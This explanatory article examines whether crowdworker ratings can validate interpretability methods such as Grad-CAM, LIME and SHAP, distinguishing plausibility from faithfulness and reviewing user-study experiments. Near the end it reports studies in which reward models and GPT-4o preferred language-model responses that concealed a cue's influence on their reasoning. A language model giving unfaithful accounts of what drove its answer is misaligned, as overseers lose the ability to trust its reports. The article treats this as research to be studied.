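# Crowdworker judgment as a yardstick for interpretability methods

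## What lay raters are asked when they judge an explanation

Interpretability research, or explainable AI (XAI), studies why a machine learning model gave a particular output, or what some part inside the model does. An explanation method is a procedure for answering either question. The many existing methods often give conflicting results, and for most models nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, so researchers often ask people to judge. They post explanations on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, pay workers without special training a small sum per item, and report which method these crowdworkers liked better or found clearer. Researchers disagree about whether such ratings reveal anything about the model or only about the raters' taste, and the answer depends a good deal on what the workers saw and which question they answered.

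### The explanations

The most familiar explanation for image classifiers is a saliency map, a heat map over the picture showing which parts mattered most to the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name, uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map highlights the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

The arithmetic behind such a map is short. The last convolutional layer of the network outputs a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid (14 by 14 cells in the networks of the paper) that records where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of a feature map, which is how much the score would move if that cell changed a little. It averages these gradients into one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

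weight of map k = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat at cell (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ weightₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

For text, the counterpart of a saliency map is a highlighted passage. If a classifier labels a film review negative, the explanation might highlight the words "dull" and "lifeless" because they contributed most to that label. Saliency maps and highlights are both feature attributions, which score each part of the input by its importance to the output.

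Other explanations are about part of the model. A neuron description, for example, is a short text describing which inputs activate a neuron. In the crowd study in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), the candidate descriptions for one neuron included "blinds", "grid" and "monochrome patterns".

A language model can also explain in ordinary sentences why it gave an answer. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, justify correct answers that they supplied rather than its own. Given that the result of applying for a job is "being employed", GPT-3 explained, in nearly these words, that an application can lead to employment, which is a good outcome. The researchers supplied the answers because in pilot studies they had found it hard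 to stop raters from marking down an explanation whenever they disagreed with the answer it defended.

### The questions

The simplest task is a choice between two explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues showed workers a question, its correct answer and two explanations, one from GPT-3 and one that an earlier crowdworker had written for a public dataset. Three workers judged each of 250 items. For one dataset of commonsense explanations, which contains many ungrammatical entries, workers preferred GPT-3's explanation in 44.8% of comparisons and the human one in 20.3%, and the rest were ties. When the researchers replaced the dataset explanations in GPT-3's prompt with carefully written ones of their own, the preference for GPT-3 rose to 78.9%. On a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, workers still preferred the human explanations, by 49.6% to 40.7%, even with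 the researchers' examples in the prompt. Workers could rank the explanations even though GPT-3 had not chosen any of the answers, so its explanations could not be right or wrong about how it had reached a decision.

Image studies use the same format with two saliency maps. For *Grad-CAM++* (2017), 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning compared maps from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 250 images and picked the one they felt best described the object in the picture. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM scored 56.08. The researchers took this as evidence that the new maps inspire more trust in the classifier, although they had asked the raters about the object and not about trust.

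A second format is the rating scale. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) built the widely applicable Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate eight statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The statements cover, for example, whether users understand from the explanation how the system works, whether the explanation seems complete, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, and accordingly no item tests whether they actually understand it.

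To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, the team had eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday matters such as how cruise control works. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some factual errors. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. This gap was large but, with so few raters, fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the bad versions were worse in several ways, it is unclear whether the volunteers noticed the errors or only the lack of detail.

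Workers can also rate the model behind an explanation. In a second experiment for *Grad-CAM*, 54 workers saw visualisations from two image classifiers that had both given the correct answer, and rated from −2 to +2 which classifier seemed more reliable. This question has a right answer, because one classifier was more accurate overall. Workers favoured the more accurate classifier by an average of 1.27 when the visualisations came from a sharper variant of Grad-CAM, and by 1.00 when they came from an older method.

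To evaluate a description of a neuron, workers judge how well it matches a set of images. The researcher runs a large image collection through the network and shows workers the ten images that activate the neuron most strongly, next to the description. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* asked workers, "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" They answered on a scale from 1 to 5 for each of four competing descriptions, then chose the best match. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic method for writing such descriptions, used the same ten-image format with three raters per neuron. The workers' answers are about the ten images, so they bear on the neuron only so far as those images represent what it responds to.

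In a marking task, workers see an input with its label and mark the words or image regions that justify the label. They don't judge any explanation themselves. The researcher scores each explanation method by how much its highlights overlap with the workers' marks. One common score is intersection over union, the number of words or pixels that both the worker and the method selected, divided by the number that either selected. If a worker marks "dull", "lifeless" and "boring" in the film review, and a method highlights "dull", "lifeless" and "the", they share two of the four selected words, so the score is 0.5.

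*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) used a correlation instead of this ratio. Thirty-six Mechanical Turk workers selected cells of a grid over each picture, and the researchers correlated the selections with the average heat in each cell. They called the result "CAM Truthfulness Selection Similarity", although it measures agreement with the workers. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) objects to using such overlap scores to test correctness. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, an accurate map will mark the tracks and score badly against a person who marked the train.

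### Plausibility, fluency and faithfulness

A rating could reflect several properties of an explanation, which most researchers now distinguish using terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper also mentions readability as a further property. Fluency is a slightly broader term for readability that covers how well an explanation reads or looks, regardless of what it says. Some researchers use "persuasiveness" for plausibility and "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for faithfulness.

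An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. It learns what people tend to say in support of such decisions, but nothing guarantees that its sentences describe what the model did. The harm depends on how the explanation is used. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They think human judgment of quality measures only plausibility. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses some information by simplifying the model.

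Fluency is harder to isolate, because a well-written explanation is usually more convincing too. Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers rate explanations on separate attributes and on overall acceptability, then computed rank correlations between the ratings. Grammar correlated most strongly with acceptability, at 0.31, compared with 0.22 for support for the answer, 0.17 for factual accuracy and 0.05 for new information. All of these correlations are weak, so acceptability must depend on more than grammar, but it is a little worrying that grammar ranked first.

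A visualisation can also look good without helping raters identify what it shows. In the first *Grad-CAM* experiment, 43 workers looked at a visualisation and said which of two object categories it depicted. They were right 53.33% of the time with Deconvolution and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, both close to a coin toss, although the researchers thought Guided Backpropagation looked better. Adding Grad-CAM to either method raised the figure to 61.23%.

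### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Crowd ratings are one of several ways to evaluate interpretability methods. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the field's standard way of sorting them, by how close the test comes to real use.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts explanations into a real task with the people who do that task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether their work improves. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations that other humans have written.
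- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people but simplifies the task until lay people can do it.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for quality, for instance how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model in question.

The crowd tasks belong to the middle level, where participants are plentiful and inexpensive but lack expertise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a crowd study of neuron descriptions, warns that lay raters often make mistakes and might favour simple descriptions over ones that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

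Tasks within this level differ greatly in what the rater has to do. In one, the rater chooses between two explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a "basic face-validity test made quantitative", meaning a count of how many people think an explanation looks right. Two other tasks they include test simulatability, which is how well someone with an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, the rater sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the rater sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed version of the input.

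That wording of the counterfactual task comes from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Doshi-Velez and Kim had originally asked people what change to the input would produce a desired output, but Hase and Bansal found predictions easier to collect in quantity. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still defines the task their way. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives prediction tasks to language models as well as human users. In both cases, predictions are compared with the actual output of the model being explained, even when that output is wrong, so finding an explanation pleasant does not in itself improve a rater's score.

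### How often researchers test on people, and how well

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) remarked that few studies had used human subjects to assess explanations. Several teams have since tried to estimate how common such studies are, and their estimates differ widely.

The lowest estimate of the share of explainable AI papers that test their methods on people is the 0.7% given in the abstract of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). They started with 18,254 papers in the Scopus database whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a close equivalent, then kept the 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They scored these by hand, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their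 method on people in some form. The 0.7% is 128 out of 18,254. Among the 237 on-topic papers they scored, the share was 54%.

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues calculated it as if none of the 18,001 papers outside their narrower search had tested anything on people. That search required a word like "human" or "user" right before a word like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "study", so it missed abstracts that mentioned a "user study" unless they also used one of the listed phrases. In *Position*, a call for better user studies, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that contain them, more than four times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. The two teams drew on different pools of papers, but a gap that large is hard to explain if 128 is close to the full count. Suh and colleagues allow for a large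 error and point out that even ten times their figure would be only 7%.

Counts at the main machine-learning conferences are higher. In *Position*, a call for firmer foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The researchers used a language model to answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own on 88% of a sample of 25. They excluded human–computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common. An older review by Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, found tests with users in one in five of 300 conference papers. Between a tenth and a fifth is probably a fairer estimate for this part of the literature.

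Of the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' check, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, and some relied on two or three experts. Many of the questions were also weak. Some studies asked "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", and others compared the new method with an explanation that had grammatical errors or obvious flaws in its logic. A new method is very likely to win that second comparison, and may do so only because its explanation is more fluent.

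Pičulin and colleagues reach a similar verdict on their 607 papers. Most of the user studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and bore little resemblance to real users or applications. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which are texts or pictures that have the form of an explanation but carry no information about the model. Without that control, a high rating may only mean that people like being given a reason, whatever it is. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% named not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation as a difficulty in their work.

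The HiResCAM paper contains a small crowd study in which the workers' impressions can, unusually, be checked against a mathematical result. HiResCAM skips Grad-CAM's averaging step and multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient. In a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of those cells plus a constant, so the products are exactly what each location contributed to the score. Grad-CAM's maps do not match those contributions in the networks the study used.

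Forty-two Mechanical Turk workers compared the two maps on 250 image-and-label pairs, with five answers to each question. For 18 of the 20 object classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be more focused on the object. For sofas the split was 80% to 13%. Nobody asked them which map was the better explanation. If they had been asked the *Grad-CAM++* question, which map best describes the object, they would quite possibly have picked Grad-CAM, even though it is less accurate about what each location contributed at the last convolutional layer, the only layer considered here. A crowd preference therefore doesn't establish whether people learn more that is true about the model from the method they prefer.

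## Why a high rating cannot by itself show that an explanation is faithful

In a typical crowd task the rater sees an input x, the model's output f(x) and an explanation e. Everything else comes from the rater's own head: what wolves look like, what makes a film review negative, what counts as a good reason. So the rating is a function of three things,

rating = R(x, f(x), e)

where R stands for the rater's knowledge and taste. Faithfulness depends on the whole model f:

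faithfulness = F(x, f, e)

The difference between a model f and its answer f(x) matters because many different models can give the same answer to the same input. If two models agree on x and come with the same explanation, the rater sees identical material in both cases, so the ratings can differ only by chance, even if the explanation is true of one model and false of the other.

Suppose two classifiers both label a photo of a wolf in snow as "wolf". Classifier A relies on the animal's shape, and classifier B relies on the snow. An explanation method produces a map that highlights the animal for both. Workers will probably like this map, since a muzzle and ears are good reasons to call something a wolf, and they will like it equally in both cases, but it is faithful only to A. If another method correctly highlights the snow for B, workers will probably rate its map lower, because snow is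 a bad reason to call anything a wolf. If they have to choose between the two methods on classifier B, they will choose the unfaithful one.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a classifier like B to test LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. They trained it on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the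 background as a possible basis for its predictions. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same photos, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although there was no comparison group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. The explanations worked because they pointed to a reason the students knew was bad.

Adding more raters makes the estimate of R more precise, but R still does not contain f. The same problem affects automatic scores that compare an explanation with regions or words people have marked. As *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out, such scores rest on prior knowledge that is independent of the model. To learn about faithfulness, a researcher has to inspect the model or change something, for instance by randomising its weights and checking whether the explanation changes too.

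### When a rating does carry information

Ratings can be informative about faithfulness in two cases. In the first, the rater knows how the model works and can compare the explanation with it. In the second, the model happens to work the way the rater expects, so the plausible explanation is also the faithful one.

The second condition is probably common, which may explain why ratings often seem to give sensible results. Suppose a proportion p of wolf classifiers rely on the animal and the rest rely on the background. A map that highlights the animal is then faithful with probability p. If p is 0.95, a worker who always prefers such maps will nearly always prefer a faithful one. But this success depends entirely on p being high, and the worker's ratings provide no evidence of that.

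Suppose one method always highlights the animal, without using the classifier. Another accurately highlights what each classifier relies on, which is the animal for a proportion p of classifiers and the background for the rest. Workers who prefer highlighted animals will give the first method top marks on every classifier, but the second only on a proportion p of them. The first method therefore gets higher ratings overall whenever p is below 1.

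The classifiers on which the two methods differ are also the ones for which people most need explanations. If a model works as everybody supposes, a faithful explanation is reassuring but changes little. Much of the practical value of explanation methods comes from exposing flaws that nobody expected, such as reliance on the background or a bias against some group. People's expectations about a model with such a flaw are wrong, so an explanation that exposes it will look implausible. The same can happen when a model has found a real pattern that people don't yet know about.

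### Raters who know the model

The first condition, that the rater knows the model, held in a series of experiments on SHAP, one of the most widely used feature attribution methods. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties they considered desirable. One of these is consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

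"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also tests whether Shapley values match human intuition. The test assumes that good explanations should be "consistent with explanations from humans who understand that model". It therefore uses rules simple enough to explain to workers on Mechanical Turk, who divided the credit themselves instead of rating finished explanations.

In one task, 30 people considered a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either fever or cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They had to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms. If fever comes first, it adds 5 and cough then takes away 3. If cough comes first, the numbers are reversed. Measured from a patient with no symptoms, each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3:

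fever = cough = ½ · (5 − 3) = 1

In another task, 52 people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because that is the average of the $4 he adds if he comes before the first man and the $0 he adds if he comes after. Lundberg and Lee compared the attribution methods with the most common human answer in each task. They found that SHAP matched it much more closely than LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that scores inputs by how far they move the output from a reference value.

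Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 workers the model itself, a small decision tree for the risk of a disease. The risk was 80 for people with both fever and cough and about 0 for everyone else, which gives an average of 20. The workers had to divide the rise from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split of 30 points each, the same as SHAP's. Fewer people gave more to fever, the first question in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough. An older method, Saabas, follows the path through the tree and credits each question with the change in expected risk at that step, so it gives fever 20 points and cough 40. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports a similar study with 33 workers and four small trees. The methods based on Shapley values matched the human consensus in all twelve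 cases, while Saabas differed significantly in several.

Jacovi and Goldberg list the 2017 paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. That seems a little harsh for these experiments, because the workers knew the complete rule and could check any attribution against it. The experiments support a convention for dividing credit when one already knows exactly how the outcome came about, though even then some workers in the 2018 study disagreed with the majority. The results can't show that SHAP scores for a large neural network are accurate, because nobody can hold the rule of such a network in mind and the software has to approximate the scores, often by assuming that features are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation.

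### The critique of plausibility as a criterion

Judging methods by plausibility is common. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers that introduced new explanation methods. By the count in Jin, Li and Hamarneh's *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Jin and colleagues examine six reasons people give for using plausibility and reject them all as grounds for judging a method. For most of the argument they assume that the explanations are reasonably faithful, so their objections go beyond the limits on what a rater can see.

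An explanation can be clear without being plausible, though Jin and colleagues agree that plausible explanations are often easier to understand. In their example, a classifier that tells bees from flies relies on the flower the insect is sitting on. A heat map over the flower might puzzle people by itself. If a line of text names the flower as the feature, they understand at once what the classifier is doing, and also that it is a bad way to recognise a bee.

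Jin and colleagues use a causal diagram to dispute the claim that plausible explanations make a model more transparent. Plausibility comes from comparing the explanation with human knowledge, and faithfulness from comparing it with the model, so the two are independent once the explanation is fixed. This is correct, but it only shows that a rating adds no information about faithfulness for someone who already has the explanation and knows how it was produced. It doesn't show that highly rated explanations are no more faithful than others, because plausibility and faithfulness could still be correlated across many explanations, as they would be if most models worked the way people expect.

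One argument about trust is that a plausible explanation makes people more likely to accept the answer it accompanies. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with the help of an AI system and rated from 0 to 10 how well each heat map matched their own judgment. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the system and 3.82 when it did not. Agreement doesn't always mean acceptance, since a doctor may reach the same answer alone, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how easy each case was.

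Trust of this kind helps only if it depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose the system is right with probability a, the person alone is right with probability h, and the person accepts the system's answer with probability q, whether or not it is correct. If people who reject the answer fall back on their own independent judgment, the accuracy of the pair is

team accuracy = q · a + (1 − q) · h

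If a person accepts a system's answers at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, and answers the remaining questions themselves, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the system's accuracy and the person's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If the system is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, the pair does at best as well as the system alone. But if the person accepts 90% of the system's correct answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, the pair's accuracy rises to about 87%. Jin and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that plausibility is useful to the extent that it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. They call plausible explanations of wrong answers misleading, and expect users who discover many of them to lose trust in the whole system.

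We judge a person's explanation partly by how sensible it is, and this habit can lead us to treat human explanations as the correct answers for a machine. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a microscope, which nobody would evaluate by how closely its image matches what the viewer expected. They also point out that a plausibility score measures the model and the explanation method together. If a team retrains a classifier until its heat maps fall on the animal, the classifier may well have improved, but the method that draws the maps has not changed. People also assume that a good argument makes its conclusion more likely to be true, but most explanation methods are not designed in a way that makes this hold for a model's predictions.

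### What happens when researchers select for ratings

Suppose a team tries many variants of a method and keeps the one that workers rate highest. A variant can score well because it accurately explains a sensible model, or because it tends to highlight the main object whatever the model does. The ratings don't distinguish between these reasons, and when the model is flawed, they favour variants that highlight the main object anyway. If many papers select methods this way, explanations could look steadily better without becoming more faithful.

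Jin and colleagues offer some evidence of harm from this kind of selection. They applied 16 explanation methods to classifiers that graded brain tumours with about 89% accuracy, and measured plausibility as the share of each heat map's salient features that fell inside a human-drawn outline of the tumour. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. The correlation was strong, but it follows almost directly from the definition of a misleading explanation. The classifiers made the same mistakes whichever method explained them, so a method that makes all its maps more plausible also makes the maps for wrong answers more plausible. A method could avoid this only by raising plausibility mainly for correct answers. The group's earlier results on whether plausibility tracks correctness are mixed. One study found no significant difference in plausibility between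 correct and incorrect predictions, and another found correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility.

Language models provide a more direct case, because developers train many of them on preference ratings. The rater, usually a reward model standing in for a person, has access only to the text. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) gave language models a cue to the answer while discouraging them from using it. On average, reward models gave higher scores to responses that did not acknowledge using the cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored responses that either admitted or left out a cue's influence. For the reasoning models in the study, it preferred the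 unfaithful response in 63% to 71% of comparisons. Some of the prompts contained instructions that could explain this preference, but it was also strong for two cues without such instructions. Both results come from automated raters. Crowdworkers might be more forgiving of an honest admission, but they would have no better way to tell whether a cue had influenced a response that didn't mention it.

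### An explanation that nobody understands

A complete list of a neural network's weights is perfectly faithful but explains nothing to anyone. This is the main reply to the arguments above, and it is a strong one. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explanations are "only valuable if they are understandable and actionable" to the people who use them, and that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely enough. A loan applicant may correctly learn that being younger would have changed the decision, but can't change their age. A saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already found, without indicating the diagnosis or what to do next.

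Several researchers defend plausibility. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) arranges the criteria in a hierarchy, in which an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists plausibility as a property explanations should have, partly because it improves acceptance. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and suggests that explanations that make sense in their situation may serve them better. It also concedes that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model. Most recently, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model's explanation of its own answer can be very plausible, doubtfully faithful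 and still highly useful for deciding what to do.

The weak step in this argument is from "people must understand it" to "people must find it plausible". The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky photos understood them very well and could see that the classifier's reason was bad. Acceptance is also a doubtful goal, since people should accept an answer only when it is likely to be right. If understanding is the goal, researchers can test it. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer is a poor substitute, and experiments would have to show whether people prefer the explanations they understand better.

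Moshkovitz and colleagues make the reply as strongly as anyone, but they do not use it to defend ratings. They want studies with people to measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, rather than whether users find them plausible, satisfying or even faithful. Of the people they surveyed, 44.1% had checked explanations against expert knowledge, which is largely a test of plausibility, and 11.8% had run a user study. Jessica Hullman uses decision theory to reach a similar position in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* Hullman criticises both studies that test only whether people find an explanation intuitive and papers that prove an explanation faithful without considering how it would be used. An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from a typical feature attribution, because it adds no information about the case beyond what is in the input. Any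 benefit must come from helping imperfect people use the input better, and only a test with a defined task can measure that.

Lay people can take part in such tests. Ribeiro and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers compare two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from uncleaned data full of clues that don't generalise, such as author names. It scored 94.0% on the original test set, compared with 88.6% for the other classifier, but only 57.3% on new web pages, compared with 69.0%. Most workers who saw explanations picked the classifier that did better on the new pages. They relied on their sense of which words were good evidence, so plausibility played a part, but they used it to judge the classifier. If they had been asked to rate the explanations instead, they might have marked LIME down for showing them the author names.

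An explanation that helps users succeed at a task is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. This may be acceptable for users who only need to know whether to rely on an output, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt this case from their faithfulness requirement. But the highlights would be useless to someone trying to find and fix the model's faults.

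Moshkovitz and colleagues also exempt one kind of work from most of their critique: "research on model internals whose primary goal is to advance scientific understanding". A biologist's account of a cell can be worth having even if it helps no patient and laypeople can't follow it, and so can an account of a neuron, if it is true and a few specialists understand it. But the boundary of the exemption is unclear, because their survey of conference papers covers mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into simpler features. They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders are worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of the paper, co-author Srinivas (2026) asks whether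 such tools let anyone do something that would otherwise be hard. If a researcher offers a neuron description to help auditors, the test is whether auditors do better with it, but if the researcher offers it as a finding about the network, the test is whether it is true of the network. Lay raters' preferences have even less bearing on the second test.

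## Experiments that compare ratings with tested understanding

Experiments can show whether people prefer explanations that help them understand a model better. The researcher asks participants to rate explanations, tests what they have learned about the model, and compares the two. In most of these tests, participants predict the model's outputs, because someone who understands why a model gives its answers should be able to predict some of them.

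### Ratings and predictions for five methods

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The researchers required this background because some explanations involved conditional probabilities. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

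Each test used one of five explanation methods. LIME listed the most influential words or personal details with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network would very probably give the same output. A decision-boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. A prototype method showed a similar example from a set the network had learned. A composite method combined the other four.

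Some earlier prediction tests were too easy because they explained the same inputs for which people had to predict the output. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes the predicted probability, which reveals the answer. Hase and Bansal tested students on different inputs from the ones explained. In their forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions on the same new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, and half of the alterations changed its output, so students could not do well by giving the true label or repeating the original output.

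Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on income. Only two of 20 comparisons gave significant results, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11 points, and the prototype method raised it on the counterfactual test by nearly 10. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because no group studied the examples a second time without explanations.

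The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation revealed the network's reasons for its output. LIME and composite explanations got the highest ratings on both tasks. LIME did improve the students' accuracy on the income task, but composite explanations had no clear effect on accuracy in any test. Prototype explanations got the lowest average rating on the income task, 4.20 compared with 5.36 for LIME, although only they clearly helped with the counterfactual test.

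Hase and Bansal then checked whether students predicted better when they had rated the explanation highly. On film reviews, a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income was almost the same. They therefore had no evidence that ratings track usefulness, but they acknowledge that they could not rule it out. A gain of five points per step would add up to a large difference over a seven-point scale.

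One of the researchers' examples shows that an explanation can make sense and still be useless for prediction. The network had labelled the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the output after the researchers replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covered only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. The network labelled the new sentence negative, and across all the methods only 7 of 13 predictions for this item were right.

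According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2020 that neither subjective ratings nor tests of how well people can predict an AI system are a good guide to how much explanations help people work with it. They recommended that researchers directly measure how well the person and the system perform together.

### Explanations of known correctness

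With real explanation methods, nobody knows exactly how faithful each explanation is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating the classifier. Each item was a random curve of 200 points, to which the researchers added either a peak, which made it class A, or a valley, which made it class B. The simulated classifier always classified the curve by this feature. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people could hardly tell by eye which one mattered.

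A heat map over the curve marked where the feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. The researchers made the explanations less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. They kept the map's colours and smoothness the same, so the less correct explanations could not be identified by their appearance.

The 200 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would give an average accuracy of .500. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

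| Correctness of explanations | Participants | Mean prediction accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because it was already close to guessing. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right.

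Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Averaged over the four groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (.24 at most). Of those who saw fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% at the 70% level and 37% at the 55% level, where the average participant did little better than guess.

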